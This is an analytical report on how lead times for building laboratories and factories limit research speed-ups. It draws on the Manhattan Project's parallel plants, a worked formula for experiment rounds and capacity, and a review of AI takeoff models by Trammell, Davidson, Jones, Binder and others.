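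S-50 was not part of the original plan. In 1942 the project's leaders had decided that thermal diffusion would take too long, but the physicist Philip Abelson continued to develop it for the navy. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Groves about Abelson's work and suggested using the process only for a first, slight enrichment. Groves ordered what amounted to 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant and gave the contractor ninety days to build them. Construction took longer, but S-50 was still the fastest of the five projects and cost only 3% as much as K-25. It drew its steam from a power station the project had already built for K-25.

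Groves combined the competing processes and added one that he had previously left out. Lenfle argues that accounts of parallel development usually miss this possibility and instead describe a race in which managers choose the best approach and drop the rest. The probability table has the same weakness. It treats each process as either a success or a failure, but several processes that would each fail alone can succeed together if each does part of the job.

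With hindsight, the government could have built a bomb without the uranium plants, which cost $1.0 billion. Hanford's plutonium fuelled the first test on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August. But in July 1944 nobody knew whether implosion would work, so abandoning uranium then would have been reckless.

### What the overlap cost

Stone & Webster, an engineering company, broke ground for Y-12 a month before the project settled the design. Groves wanted the first "racetrack", an oval of 96 separation tanks, by 1 July 1943. When operators tried it that autumn, tanks leaked and the magnets pulled tanks out of line. Welds failed, and rust and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves shut the racetrack down on 15 December and sent the coils back to their manufacturer for cleaning. The second racetrack started in January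 and had similar electrical failures and defective parts. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

A pilot plant would probably have revealed the rust and many of the bad welds. But the X-10 pilot plant took almost nine months from groundbreaking to first operation. Waiting that long for its own pilot plant would have delayed Y-12 by more than the four months it lost to breakdowns.

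K-25 was a bigger gamble because builders started on a plant with two million square feet of floor space before anyone could make a suitable barrier. In the late summer of 1943 the project gave up on making bomb-grade uranium there and planned to enrich it only to about 50%. The product turned out to be even less enriched than that, so engineers had to rework Y-12's first-stage racetracks to accept it.

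DuPont broke ground at Hanford ten weeks before X-10 first ran. X-10 was also an imperfect pilot because it was air-cooled and the Hanford reactors were water-cooled. The Oak Ridge pilot plant was still useful because it showed that one of the chemicals for extracting plutonium did not work in a later step, and DuPont changed the process at Hanford.

X-10 ran at too low a power to reveal the most dangerous fault, though. Within hours of reaching a higher power than any earlier reactor, Hanford's B Reactor began to lose power, and it shut itself down the next day. The reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs the neutrons that keep it going. DuPont's engineers had put in 2,004 fuel tubes instead of the 1,500 in the physicists' design, although some scientists had complained that the engineers were too cautious. Filling the extra tubes with fuel let the reactor overcome the xenon. Without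 them, DuPont might have had to rebuild the reactor.

The overlap at Hanford probably saved more time than it lost. Waiting for X-10's first run would have delayed Hanford by only ten weeks, but waiting for the plutonium samples of April 1944 would have delayed it by seven and a half months. Hanford's first plutonium would then have reached Los Alamos in September 1945, after Japan had surrendered.

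The early decisions made budgets unreliable. In November 1941 a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million, but the three uranium plants cost ten to twenty times that. Some of the increase came from larger estimates of how much material a bomb needed, which led Groves to double the size of Y-12 in September 1943. The project also spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite didn't work in the Hanford reactors, and used little of the heavy water they made. Planners expected 13,000 people to live at Oak Ridge, but the population reached 75,000.

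Building so much so quickly was also dangerous. Accidents at Oak Ridge and Hanford killed 62 workers and disabled 3,879 between 1943 and 1945, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Fifty-four of the dead were construction workers.

### The project as a precedent

The Manhattan Project is a useful comparison for one question, how fast a rich country can build unfamiliar plants when it gives them priority over almost everything else. People compare so many large research programmes with it that *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, in Scientific American, calls for an end to the practice.

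Groves obtained the Oak Ridge site and higher priority for scarce materials within two days of taking charge. When Y-12's magnets needed more copper than the country could spare, the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury instead. The project also hired some of the country's largest industrial companies. DuPont, which charged one dollar above its costs, moved engineers from its explosives work, while Westinghouse and General Electric made equipment for Y-12. A government could do much of this again for a few plants.

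Giving hundreds of laboratories priority at once would be harder, because priority takes workers and materials from other projects. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 0.2% of the American labour force, so fifty projects of that size would have employed a tenth of it. Even the Manhattan Project alone had trouble finding enough people. In the summer of 1943 DuPont stopped work on Hanford's chemical plants, partly because it was short of labour, and concentrated on the first reactor.

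The project's success also makes its schedule look more typical than it was. A forecaster who treats Hanford's 25 months as normal is relying on the only wartime bomb programme that succeeded. DuPont had told Groves in 1942 that mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was unlikely. Germany made little progress towards a bomb, Japan could not keep its programme supplied, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. None of these three programmes had comparable resources during the war, so they are only weak evidence that crash efforts usually fail.

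Secrecy removed much of the political argument. Gosling calls it "a blessing in disguise", because Groves could count on money as long as the White House supported him. Secrecy also slowed some work, because certain jobs required special clearance and Los Alamos had to buy supplies indirectly. A public laboratory today would have to justify to its funders a change like the doubling of Y-12, and they might reasonably ask for a pilot plant first.

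Groves also took land quickly and faced few of today's environmental rules. About 3,000 people left their homes at Oak Ridge within weeks of the army's decision to take the land, and at Hanford officials settled landowners' lawsuits out of court to save time. The law requiring federal environmental reviews dates from 1970. Hanford put its most radioactive waste in underground tanks, and the government is still cleaning up that waste and the much larger amounts added during the Cold War. The newer rules matter little for most laboratories, which need few environmental permits.

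The largest difference is that the project built several kinds of plant to produce material for one goal, whereas a research programme usually needs many copies of a laboratory to answer different questions. The closest parallels are the units that the project built more than once. Hanford's second and third reactors started in December 1944 and February 1945, each less than three months after the one before, and used the design that had already overcome the xenon problem. At Y-12, construction of more racetracks began before the first one ran, and the second had many of the same faults.

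## How much research time extra facilities save

Each extra reactor at Hanford added to the plutonium supply once it was running. An extra laboratory may save a research programme no time at all, because some experiments can't start until others have finished. The saving depends on how many experiments the programme needs (N), how many successive rounds they fall into (R), how long each one takes (d) and how many the facilities can run at once (c):

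duration = R × d × (N ÷ (R × c)).

The part in brackets is the number of batches in each round, rounded up to a whole number. Every round needs at least one batch, so the programme takes at least R × d, however many laboratories it has.

Suppose a programme needs 10,000 one-week experiments in 20 rounds of 500. A laboratory that runs 100 at a time needs five batches, or five weeks, for each round and 100 weeks for the whole programme. With ten times the capacity, each round fits into a single batch and the programme takes 20 weeks. That is only five times faster, because each round uses only 500 of the 1,000 places, and a laboratory with five times the original capacity would also finish in 20 weeks.

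New capacity can speed up only the work that remains when it opens. By week 26, the original laboratory has finished five rounds and a fifth of the sixth. The enlarged laboratory completes the sixth in a week and the remaining 14 in 14 weeks, so the programme ends in week 41.

| Tenfold capacity opens | Full rounds already finished | Programme ends | Weeks saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | Week 20 | 80 |
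| After 26 weeks | 5 | Week 41 | 59 |
| After 52 weeks | 10 | Week 62 | 38 |
| After 100 weeks or more | 20 | Week 100 | 0 |

If the old laboratory would take T0 weeks, the enlarged one would take T1 and the lead time is L, the saving is roughly

(T0 − T1) × (1 − L ÷ T0).

In this example, each week of lead time costs 0.8 weeks of the saving.

Computer scientists call the lower limit Amdahl's law. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes it as a hard upper bound on the speed-up from parallel work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which is about doing a bigger job in the same time rather than the same job faster. The owner of the enlarged laboratory could run twice as many experiments in the same time by filling the 500 empty places.

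### Rounds, test length and lead time

The next table keeps the 10,000 one-week experiments but divides them into different numbers of rounds. All durations are in weeks.

| Rounds | Original capacity | Tenfold at once | Tenfold after 26 weeks | Tenfold after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 34 | 57 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 34 | 57 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 41 | 62 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 63 | 76 |
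| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Before the expansion, all five programmes keep every machine busy for 100 weeks, so the owner can't tell from a long queue whether a new laboratory will help. That depends on how many of the waiting experiments could start today if a machine were free.

A new laboratory's lead time matters less when each experiment takes longer. If each experiment took a day, the 20-round programme would end after 14 weeks, before a laboratory with a 26-week lead time could open. If each took 13 weeks, the programme would last 25 years at the original capacity. Tenfold capacity would cut that to five years at best, if it were available from the start, and to five and a half years if it became available after 26 weeks. A laboratory for slow experiments can therefore be worth a long wait.

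Extra capacity saves more time for an owner with more programmes still to run. Suppose five 20-round programmes would take 500 weeks one after another, and the new capacity opens at week 100. The first programme has finished by then, but each of the other four takes 20 weeks instead of 100, so the last one ends at week 180. If the programmes don't depend on each other, the enlarged laboratory can run two at a time, and all five are finished by week 140.

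Building capacity in advance avoids the lead time. With a 52-week lead time, an owner who starts building a year before the programme begins saves 80 weeks instead of 38. The risk is that nobody will need the laboratory. If the programme has only a one-in-four chance of going ahead, the early start saves about ten extra weeks on average. A cheaper compromise is to prepare the rooms, power and permits early and buy the instruments once the need is clear.

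### Enzymes, batteries and chips

The table applies the formula to three kinds of research. The enzyme figures come from *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) and *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues). The seven battery rounds come from a search for better solvents in *Data-driven interfacial regulations through molecular additive screening for batteries and electrocatalysis*. The three-month tests and the ten chip rounds are the ones used earlier.

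| | Enzymes (Rapp) | Enzymes (Singh) | Battery ageing | Chip process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a round | 9 hours | 1 week | 3 months | 3 months |
| Rounds | 20 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| All rounds, one after another | 7.5 days | 4 weeks | 21 months | 30 months |

Rapp and colleagues had four AI agents search 1,352 possible versions of an enzyme for heat-tolerant ones. Each agent chose three versions per round, and robots made and tested them. The 20 rounds took just under six months instead of 7.5 days, because machines broke down, reagents ran out and a late shipment stopped work for two and a half months. Extra robots would have done little to shorten the shipping delay. The team estimates that better planning could cut the time to two months.

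Running several searches at once can also save time because the owner can stop when the first one succeeds. All four agents started from the same six enzymes, but small measurement errors led them in different directions. One found heat-resistant versions by round 7, while another took until round 17.

With enough machines, the team could also have tested all 1,352 versions in a single round. A 60-test search cost about $5,200, and testing everything would have cost roughly $65,000 if reagents and robot time rose in proportion. That is a reasonable price for saving months, but most problems have more possible answers. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that combining parallel and successive trials gives higher profits, and that backing more approaches is profitable when each is less likely to succeed.

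Singh and colleagues improved two enzymes in four weeks, testing fewer than 500 versions of each. The best versions were about 16 and 26 times as active as the originals. Each round added one mutation to versions from the previous round, and robots usually built the new DNA from the old. More robots would let the team improve more enzymes at once, but would probably not speed up the work on either one.

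For batteries, a shorter test can save more time than extra channels. Suppose each of the seven rounds tests 60 cells on 20 channels. With three-month tests, the programme takes 63 months, and tripling the channels cuts it to 21. But tests can take longer as the cells improve. In a data set used in *Improved Battery Cycle Life Prediction Using a Hybrid Data‐Driven Model*, 124 cells lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles. At an hour per cycle, the worst cell fails within a week and the best after 96 days, so the most promising cells delay the next round.

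*A generic battery-cycling optimization framework with learned sampling and early stopping strategies* (Deng, Kim and Lu, 2022) proposes stopping unpromising cells early, which frees their channels but doesn't shorten the test of the best cell. Predicting that cell's life from its early cycles shortens the test. If 100 cycles are enough for the prediction, which is within the range that *Architecting Anode Current Collectors for Practical Anode-Free Alkali Metal Batteries* gives for lithium-ion cells, each round takes about four days. With 60 channels, the seven rounds and a full-length test of the best cell would take about four months.

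In chip development, wafers spend most of each three-month round waiting for tools, so a second line can shorten the rounds. In the earlier queueing model, it cuts each round from 90 days to 30, so a ten-round programme with both lines from the start would take about 10 months instead of 30. Most of that saving is lost because a second line takes so long to set up. If it opened after 21 months, as the Belgian line NanoIC did, engineers would already have finished seven rounds. The other three would take three months instead of nine, saving six months. Giving urgent wafers priority on the first line would shorten the rounds almost as much without the wait, so the second line is mainly useful for the next generation of chips.

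### Trammell's limit on parallel research

The formula assumes that someone can plan enough useful experiments to fill each round. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) questions whether this will remain true when AI multiplies the number of researchers. A laboratory that doubles its researchers may get the same discovery twice, which is worth little more than getting it once, whereas a company that doubles its factories can double its output.

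Trammell, who works at Epoch AI, also argues that there is a limit to how many researchers can do useful work at once. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that raises this limit, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the means of dividing up their work.

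In the formula, duplicated experiments increase N. If half of the experiments in the worked example repeat others, the original laboratory needs 200 weeks instead of 100, but the enlarged one still needs only 20 because the duplicates fill its empty places. Poor coordination limits how much of c anyone can use. Dependent experiments set the minimum time, R × d, so even a million AI researchers who planned every round instantly would have to wait 20 weeks.

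AI research has slow steps too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a model can take three months or more, about as long as a battery ageing test. They found no direct evidence of how much such steps would limit progress. Developers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an already trained model, but nobody knows how far a model can be improved this way.

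Trammell distinguishes three cases once AI has automated research:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | It accelerates as the usual growth models predict |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than technology in general | It still accelerates explosively, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may be faster than today but does not keep accelerating |

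Trammell still thinks a technological explosion is likely. AI researchers may also become more intelligent, and developers could make their thinking more varied than that of human colleagues. Copies of today's AI systems share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

How quickly the ceiling rises is unknown, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied it. To study it, he proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. In his longer paper, he also suggests checking whether past improvements to such a model depended on one another. If they didn't, researchers could have found them all at once.

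Several recent experiments come close to the first test. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents real robots and had them learn to push a T-shaped block into place and insert pins into holes. *Agensh* (2026) had groups of agents recreate pandoc, a document converter, within six hours. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four on tasks that included an optimization puzzle and research on training a small language model.

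| Task | Increase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 1 to 8 robots, each with an agent | About 5 hours down to 2 |
| Inserting pins | 1 to 8 robots, each with an agent | Over 1.5 hours down to about 40 minutes |
| Recreating pandoc | 1 to 128 agents | Tests passed rise from 34% to 51% |
| Recreating pandoc | 128 to 1,024 agents | Tests passed rise from 51% to 55% |
| Optimization puzzle | 1 to 4 agents | Best score rises by 21% |
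| Language-model training | 1 to 4 agents | No gain |

The robot results are the most relevant to laboratories. Eight times as many robots made the work only a little more than twice as fast. If about a third of the work couldn't be divided and the rest split perfectly, that would explain the result, and no number of robots could have made the work much more than three times faster. But some of the lost speed was due to coordination. In the larger teams, agents spent more of their time summarising each other's work, and each robot spent less of its time running experiments.

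Better organisation can recover part of such losses. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialised roles and shared results wrote programs for graphics chips that took 2% to 28% less time to run than programs written by agents working independently. This is an example of the technology Trammell has in mind, but a single improvement doesn't show how fast further improvements will come.

*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for how the performance of AI research agents depends on their number and the time available. In the formula, extra agents help less and less, but with enough of them, performance approaches 100% however short the time. The researchers chose the formula to have that property, so its fit to present-day teams can't show whether Trammell's ceiling exists.

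### Yudkowsky and Soares on faster thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think experiments would slow a superhuman AI much less than people expect, because a capable mind would redesign them. They make this case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that thinking a thousand times faster doesn't make research a thousand times faster, and compare this to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of riding and one hour in the shop. Replacing the horse with a car ten times faster cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same.

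How much that helps depends on which number it reduces. The table shows the worked example again.

| What better thinking halves | 100 experiments at a time | 1,000 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Number of experiments, N | 60 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Number of rounds, R | 100 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Length of each experiment, d | 50 weeks | 10 weeks |

Halving N saves only 40 weeks in the small laboratory because each round then has 250 experiments and its third batch is half empty. Shorter tests are the only improvement that helps both laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of all three:

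| Their example | What it changes | How convincing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer in existing data, as Einstein did | Lowers N and sometimes R | Strong where good data already exist |
| Learning to control robots in simulation | Lowers N and R | Mixed, because real machines behave less predictably |
| Finding a faster test that is just as reliable | Lowers d | Strong for some batteries and other familiar products |
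| Running many quick, less reliable tests | Lowers d, raises N | Good if the errors are independent |
| Combining many tests in one complicated experiment | Lowers N, and R if it covers later questions | Good if the effects can be separated |
| Packing a space probe with adaptable instruments | Lowers R, counted in launches | Strong, but engineers must foresee what it will need |
| Making one bacterium that produces many drugs, or obeys radio signals | Lowers N or d | Speculative, and developing it takes experiments too |
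| Building a device that works whichever of ten guesses is right | Lowers R | Good for a few cheap options |
| Improving methods during the Human Genome Project | Mainly lowers d | Strong, but says little about R |

The Human Genome Project finished two years early, after better methods had sped up the work. But almost none of its sequencing had to wait for earlier results, so the project is weak evidence about research done in many rounds that each depend on the one before.

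Einstein is a better example of reducing R. He published his finished theory of general relativity in November 1915, less than four years before it was tested in the solar eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares, who give the wait as eight years, say it did not hold up science. In 1911 Einstein had predicted only half the correct bending of starlight, and he corrected the figure by further thought, without eclipse measurements, which supports their argument. However, he could check the finished theory against Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had measured the orbit for generations, and a chemist with a new battery material has no such records.

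Simulation has the same weakness. *LLMs as Representation Generators for Gradient‐Free Scientific Optimization* describes a search for fast-charging methods run entirely in simulation, but a simulated battery can wear out only in ways that the simulation models. When Xiao and colleagues compared simulated and real robots, all three of their AI agents learned to push the block into place in the simulator, but two failed on real robots. These were models from the first half of 2026, so newer ones might do better.

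Quick tests work well when their errors are random. If a quick test gives the right answer 80% of the time, the majority of seven independent tests is right 97% of the time. Repeating a test doesn't help if every run has the same fault. For example, tests on seven catalyst samples aged by heating could all give the same wrong answer.

Preparing for several possible outcomes costs money, but it can avoid waiting to learn which one occurs. Engineers gave a 1977 test satellite for GPS a correction for relativity that could be switched on or off, so the satellite could work whether or not Einstein was right. This was cheap because there were only two possibilities. The Manhattan Project spent far more on backing several processes at once.

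In some laboratories, AI analysis already takes little of the total time. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed short pieces of DNA or RNA that bind to chosen targets and, after the first round, analysed the results themselves. Each of the three rounds still required about ten days of lab work by people. Instant analysis would not shorten those roughly 30 days, but an agent that needed one fewer round would save about ten of them.

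If AI improves experiments as much as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, a new laboratory could become less useful to the programme it was meant for. If AI cut the worked example to five rounds of one-day experiments, the original laboratory would finish all 10,000 experiments in 100 days. A new laboratory with a 26-week lead time would then open too late to help, unless the AI had more experiments waiting by then.

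## What AI takeoff models assume about experimental capacity

Few models of AI takeoff represent laboratories directly. Most measure experimental capacity by something easier to count, such as computer chips, research spending or robots. Modellers can leave out construction time if the experiments run on chips that developers already own. It matters a great deal when robots have to build everything first, and modellers disagree about how long that would take.

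### Software-only models

In a software-only takeoff, AI systems improve AI programs on existing computers. The experiments are trial runs of new training methods, so the "laboratory" is the computing power that developers set aside for these runs.

The non-profit AI Futures Project released a model of this kind, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It combines computing power with coding labour to estimate how many experiments a company can run, then multiplies the result by "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Software improves faster as AI takes over first the coding and then the choice of experiments. The modellers set the growth path of computing power in advance. A user who expects data centres to open late can lower that path, which slows progress. How much it slows depends on how well clever researchers can make up for the missing computers.

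Tom Davidson examines this question in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) He uses the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, with which economists describe how far one input can replace another:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the speed of progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The weight α is one half. The substitution parameter, ρ, is 1 if the two inputs are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0, enough labour can still make up for any shortage of computing power, but below zero each input limits how much progress the other can produce.

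Suppose ρ is −0.4 and AI multiplies research labour by 100 while computing power stays the same. Since 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.158)^(−2.5), or 3.9, so progress is about four times as fast. Unlimited labour would make it 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7, times as fast.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
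| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

The limits in the last column rise in proportion to K. If ρ is below zero and research labour is plentiful, doubling the computers roughly doubles the speed of progress, but progress hardly speeds up when labour doubles.

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing, which Epoch AI cited as a reason to expect a software-only takeoff to stall. Davidson reports that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, but he thinks the value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In the economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital usually changed about twofold, whereas AI could change it by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise their work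 around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that K should count experiments rather than chips, because the same chips can run twice as many experiments if programs become twice as efficient. He says software kept improving over the past ten years even though developers could run fewer and fewer experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which grew faster than the supply of chips. He offers this as a reply to the possible objection that only experiments of that size matter. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better software as well as more chips, could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

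These arguments are weaker for physical laboratories. Better software doesn't add test channels to a battery laboratory. Chemists can make some experiments smaller, but engineers build pilot plants because small experiments miss what happens in large tanks. Davidson notes that a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent of running smaller experiments. Even if ρ is close to zero for AI research, it could be much lower for chemistry or biology.

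### Benjamin Jones on bottlenecks in research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones (2025), includes laboratories directly, counting microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings as capital alongside AI. Its model divides research into tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and a parameter θ sets how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimates θ at about −1 in the median field, although it measured differences between researchers rather than between machines. At −1, the tasks combine as in Amdahl's law, so the slow ones largely determine the overall pace.

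About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Jones calculates that if AI became infinitely good at half of those non-labour tasks and nothing else changed, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. If machines also took over 90% of the researchers' tasks and became infinitely productive at everything they do, progress could be up to 225 times as fast, but that would require infinitely productive microscopes and buildings too.

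A case in between shows the effect of construction time. Suppose AI does all the researchers' work and all the computing at almost no cost. The only other cost is the physical half of the non-labour spending, a sixth of the original budget. With θ at −1, progress in the model is then 36 times as fast. Removing the other bottlenecks makes it six times as fast with existing laboratories. The other factor of six comes from moving the whole budget into laboratories, which buys six times as much capacity, but that capacity has to be built first.

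Jones assumes that research institutions can buy more experimental capacity at current prices, because research is only about 3% of the economy. His model leaves out the time needed to build it. If the new laboratories took three years to open, progress would be six times as fast for those three years and 36 times as fast only after that.

### GATE and adjustment costs

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment in AI chips and software leads to the automation of work, and then to further investment. It treats research on chips and software as spending, with no separate figure for laboratories, and leaves out productivity gains from research unrelated to AI. A user therefore can't use it to estimate the effect of doubling the number of materials laboratories in the world.

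*GATE* makes rapid expansion expensive by including an adjustment cost for both computing equipment and other capital. This extra charge grows faster than the pace of investment. In many economic models it rises with the square of that pace, so investing three times as fast makes the charge nine times as large.

An adjustment cost is a reasonable way to represent overtime or payments to jump a supplier's queue, but it represents lead times less well. An investor with enough money can pay any adjustment cost and have the capital immediately, but no payment can open a laboratory this year if it takes three years to build.

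### Robots that build robot factories

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI first to direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold, and then to run factories in which robots make more robots. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that doubling would take about one year with today's machines and abundant AI labour, a figure they reach in two ways.

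| | Factories | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly value produced | $2.6 trillion (US manufacturing, 2022) | $240,000 per robot |
| Cost of the capital | $5.4 trillion | $100,000 per robot |
| Simple doubling time | 2 years | 5 months |
| Main reason it could be longer | Complex factories often take over a year to build | New factories would have to open within weeks |
| Main reason it could be shorter | AI might make factories 2–4 times as productive | AI would replace the paid human thinking in a robot's cost |
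| Final estimate | About 1 year or less | About 1 year or less |

The $240,000 is a manual worker's yearly wage of $40,000, multiplied by three because robots can work day and night and by two because AI would direct them with the skill of the best human workers. Davidson and Hadshar trust the factory estimate more. They call their work a rough research note, and at one point they put the first doublings at a few years instead.

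This model accounts for construction time mainly through the added cost of building faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect this cost to be very large for a factory built in weeks, which is roughly fifty times faster than today. They think it would be small if the number of robots doubled every two years. They also accept that some technologies may not advance faster until the industrial expansion has begun, because researchers will be waiting for the physical infrastructure to run experiments. In that case, new laboratories would come after the first robot factories rather than at the start of a takeoff.

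They expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it doubles after every three, and the first three population doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The doubling time then falls to a few days within six years. Engineers might struggle to learn that fast. A robot population that doubled every month would grow eightfold during a three-month wear test on one generation of gearboxes.

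### Binder's industry accounts

Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate of how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own factories, mines and power stations if it reinvested everything it could. He uses government accounts of what each American industry buys from the others, and estimates that with today's production methods each doubling would take about a year.

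The present economy can't start at that rate, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder (2026) models a hypothetical planner who shifts investment toward machinery, metals and construction while keeping everyone's consumption at its current level. He measures progress by energy output, since everything else needs energy. Energy output doubles in 2.4 years if new capital works immediately, and in about four years if it takes an average of four to six months to come into use. With a one-year delay and only 30% of output saved, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

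The series also has a simple formula for the effect of delay. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), r is the growth rate if new capital worked at once and τ is the delay before it does. The actual growth rate, g, then satisfies

g = r × e^(−g × τ).

The table applies the formula to three economies, one of them far more productive than any in existence. All doubling times are in months.

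| Delay before new capital works | Would double in 12 | Would double in 6 | Would double in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 months | 13.9 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 15.7 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 1 year | 18.7 | 12 | 5.1 |
| 3 years | 28.7 | 20.4 | 10.6 |

Construction time matters more when the robots are better. A three-month delay barely affects the slowest economy but more than doubles the time the fastest takes to double in size. With a three-year delay, an economy whose factories are twelve times as productive as another's grows less than three times as fast.

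Binder puts the doubling time at four to eight months once owners redesign production for cheap robot labour. They would stop building offices, for example, and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. He also assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay and that builders match the fastest times anyone has achieved. Some delays remain because concrete has to harden, catalysts need conditioning and cells need time to grow. He allows 30 to 60 days for growing the cells that make biological drugs, with or without AI.

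He counts only the time needed to make something, so a power transformer that takes three months to make counts as three months, even if the maker has a backlog of several years. This makes sense for an economy that has been growing steadily, because the makers of transformers would have grown too. In the first years, though, buyers would still have to wait for them to expand. His transition model does limit each industry by its existing factories, but it divides the whole economy into only 71 industries, which is too coarse to show a shortage of Zeiss optics or microscope detectors.

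### The robot limits in AI 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future, which it recommends rather than predicts, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the participating countries limit the growth of robot and chip production to fourfold a year, or a doubling every six months. In 2032 the United States is limited to 80 million robots, and a permit for each one costs about $200,000.

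The scenario assumes that factories could make robots even faster, since buyers pay so much for permits. That is far more optimistic than Epoch AI's robot-production study, which gives 10 million humanoids a year as a plausible worldwide output by the end of 2030. If output quadrupled each year after that, the world would make about 108 million in 2031 and 2032 together, and the United States alone would need about three quarters of them to match the scenario. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the scenario's robots need not all be humanoids.

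Experimental capacity isn't the limiting factor in the negotiated slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with project lead Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the economy as roughly doubling every year even under the slowdown's restrictions. Laboratories that merely kept pace with the economy would also double every year.

### A century of progress in a decade

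William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They estimate that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. They accept that slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold back some fields, but expect AI to learn more from each experiment and to advance fastest in fields that need few experiments. They don't specify how long laboratories would take to build.

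Suppose AI found no such savings, and the century of progress in their claim needed as many experiments as today's laboratories would complete in a hundred years. To finish them within ten years, capacity would have to double every 1.9 years if it started growing immediately, or every 1.2 years after a delay if no new laboratory opened for the first three years. Doubling every 1.2 years is fast, but slower than Davidson and Hadshar or Binder think possible for an automated economy.

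Tests that must be run one after another are a bigger obstacle. A century has room for 400 successive three-month tests, and a decade has room for 40. A field that needs 400 rounds could finish in a decade only by shortening each test to nine days or finding a way to skip nine rounds in ten. Trammell's ceiling on parallel research concerns the same problem, which most takeoff models leave out.

### Assumed doubling times and real lead times

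Experimental capacity can double every year even if new laboratories have a lead time of three years, but only if owners start building far ahead of demand. Capacity that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years, so for every laboratory in use, seven more must already be in planning or construction. In general, the number in planning or construction for each one in use is 2^(L ÷ T) − 1, where L is the lead time and T is the doubling time.

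| Facility | Lead time | In progress per one in use, doubling every year | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic workcell in an existing room (AMP2) | 5 months | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Cryo-electron microscope | 18 months | 1.8 | 7 |
| Chip factory in Taiwan | 19 months | 2 | 8 |
| New American laboratory | 36 months | 7 | 63 |
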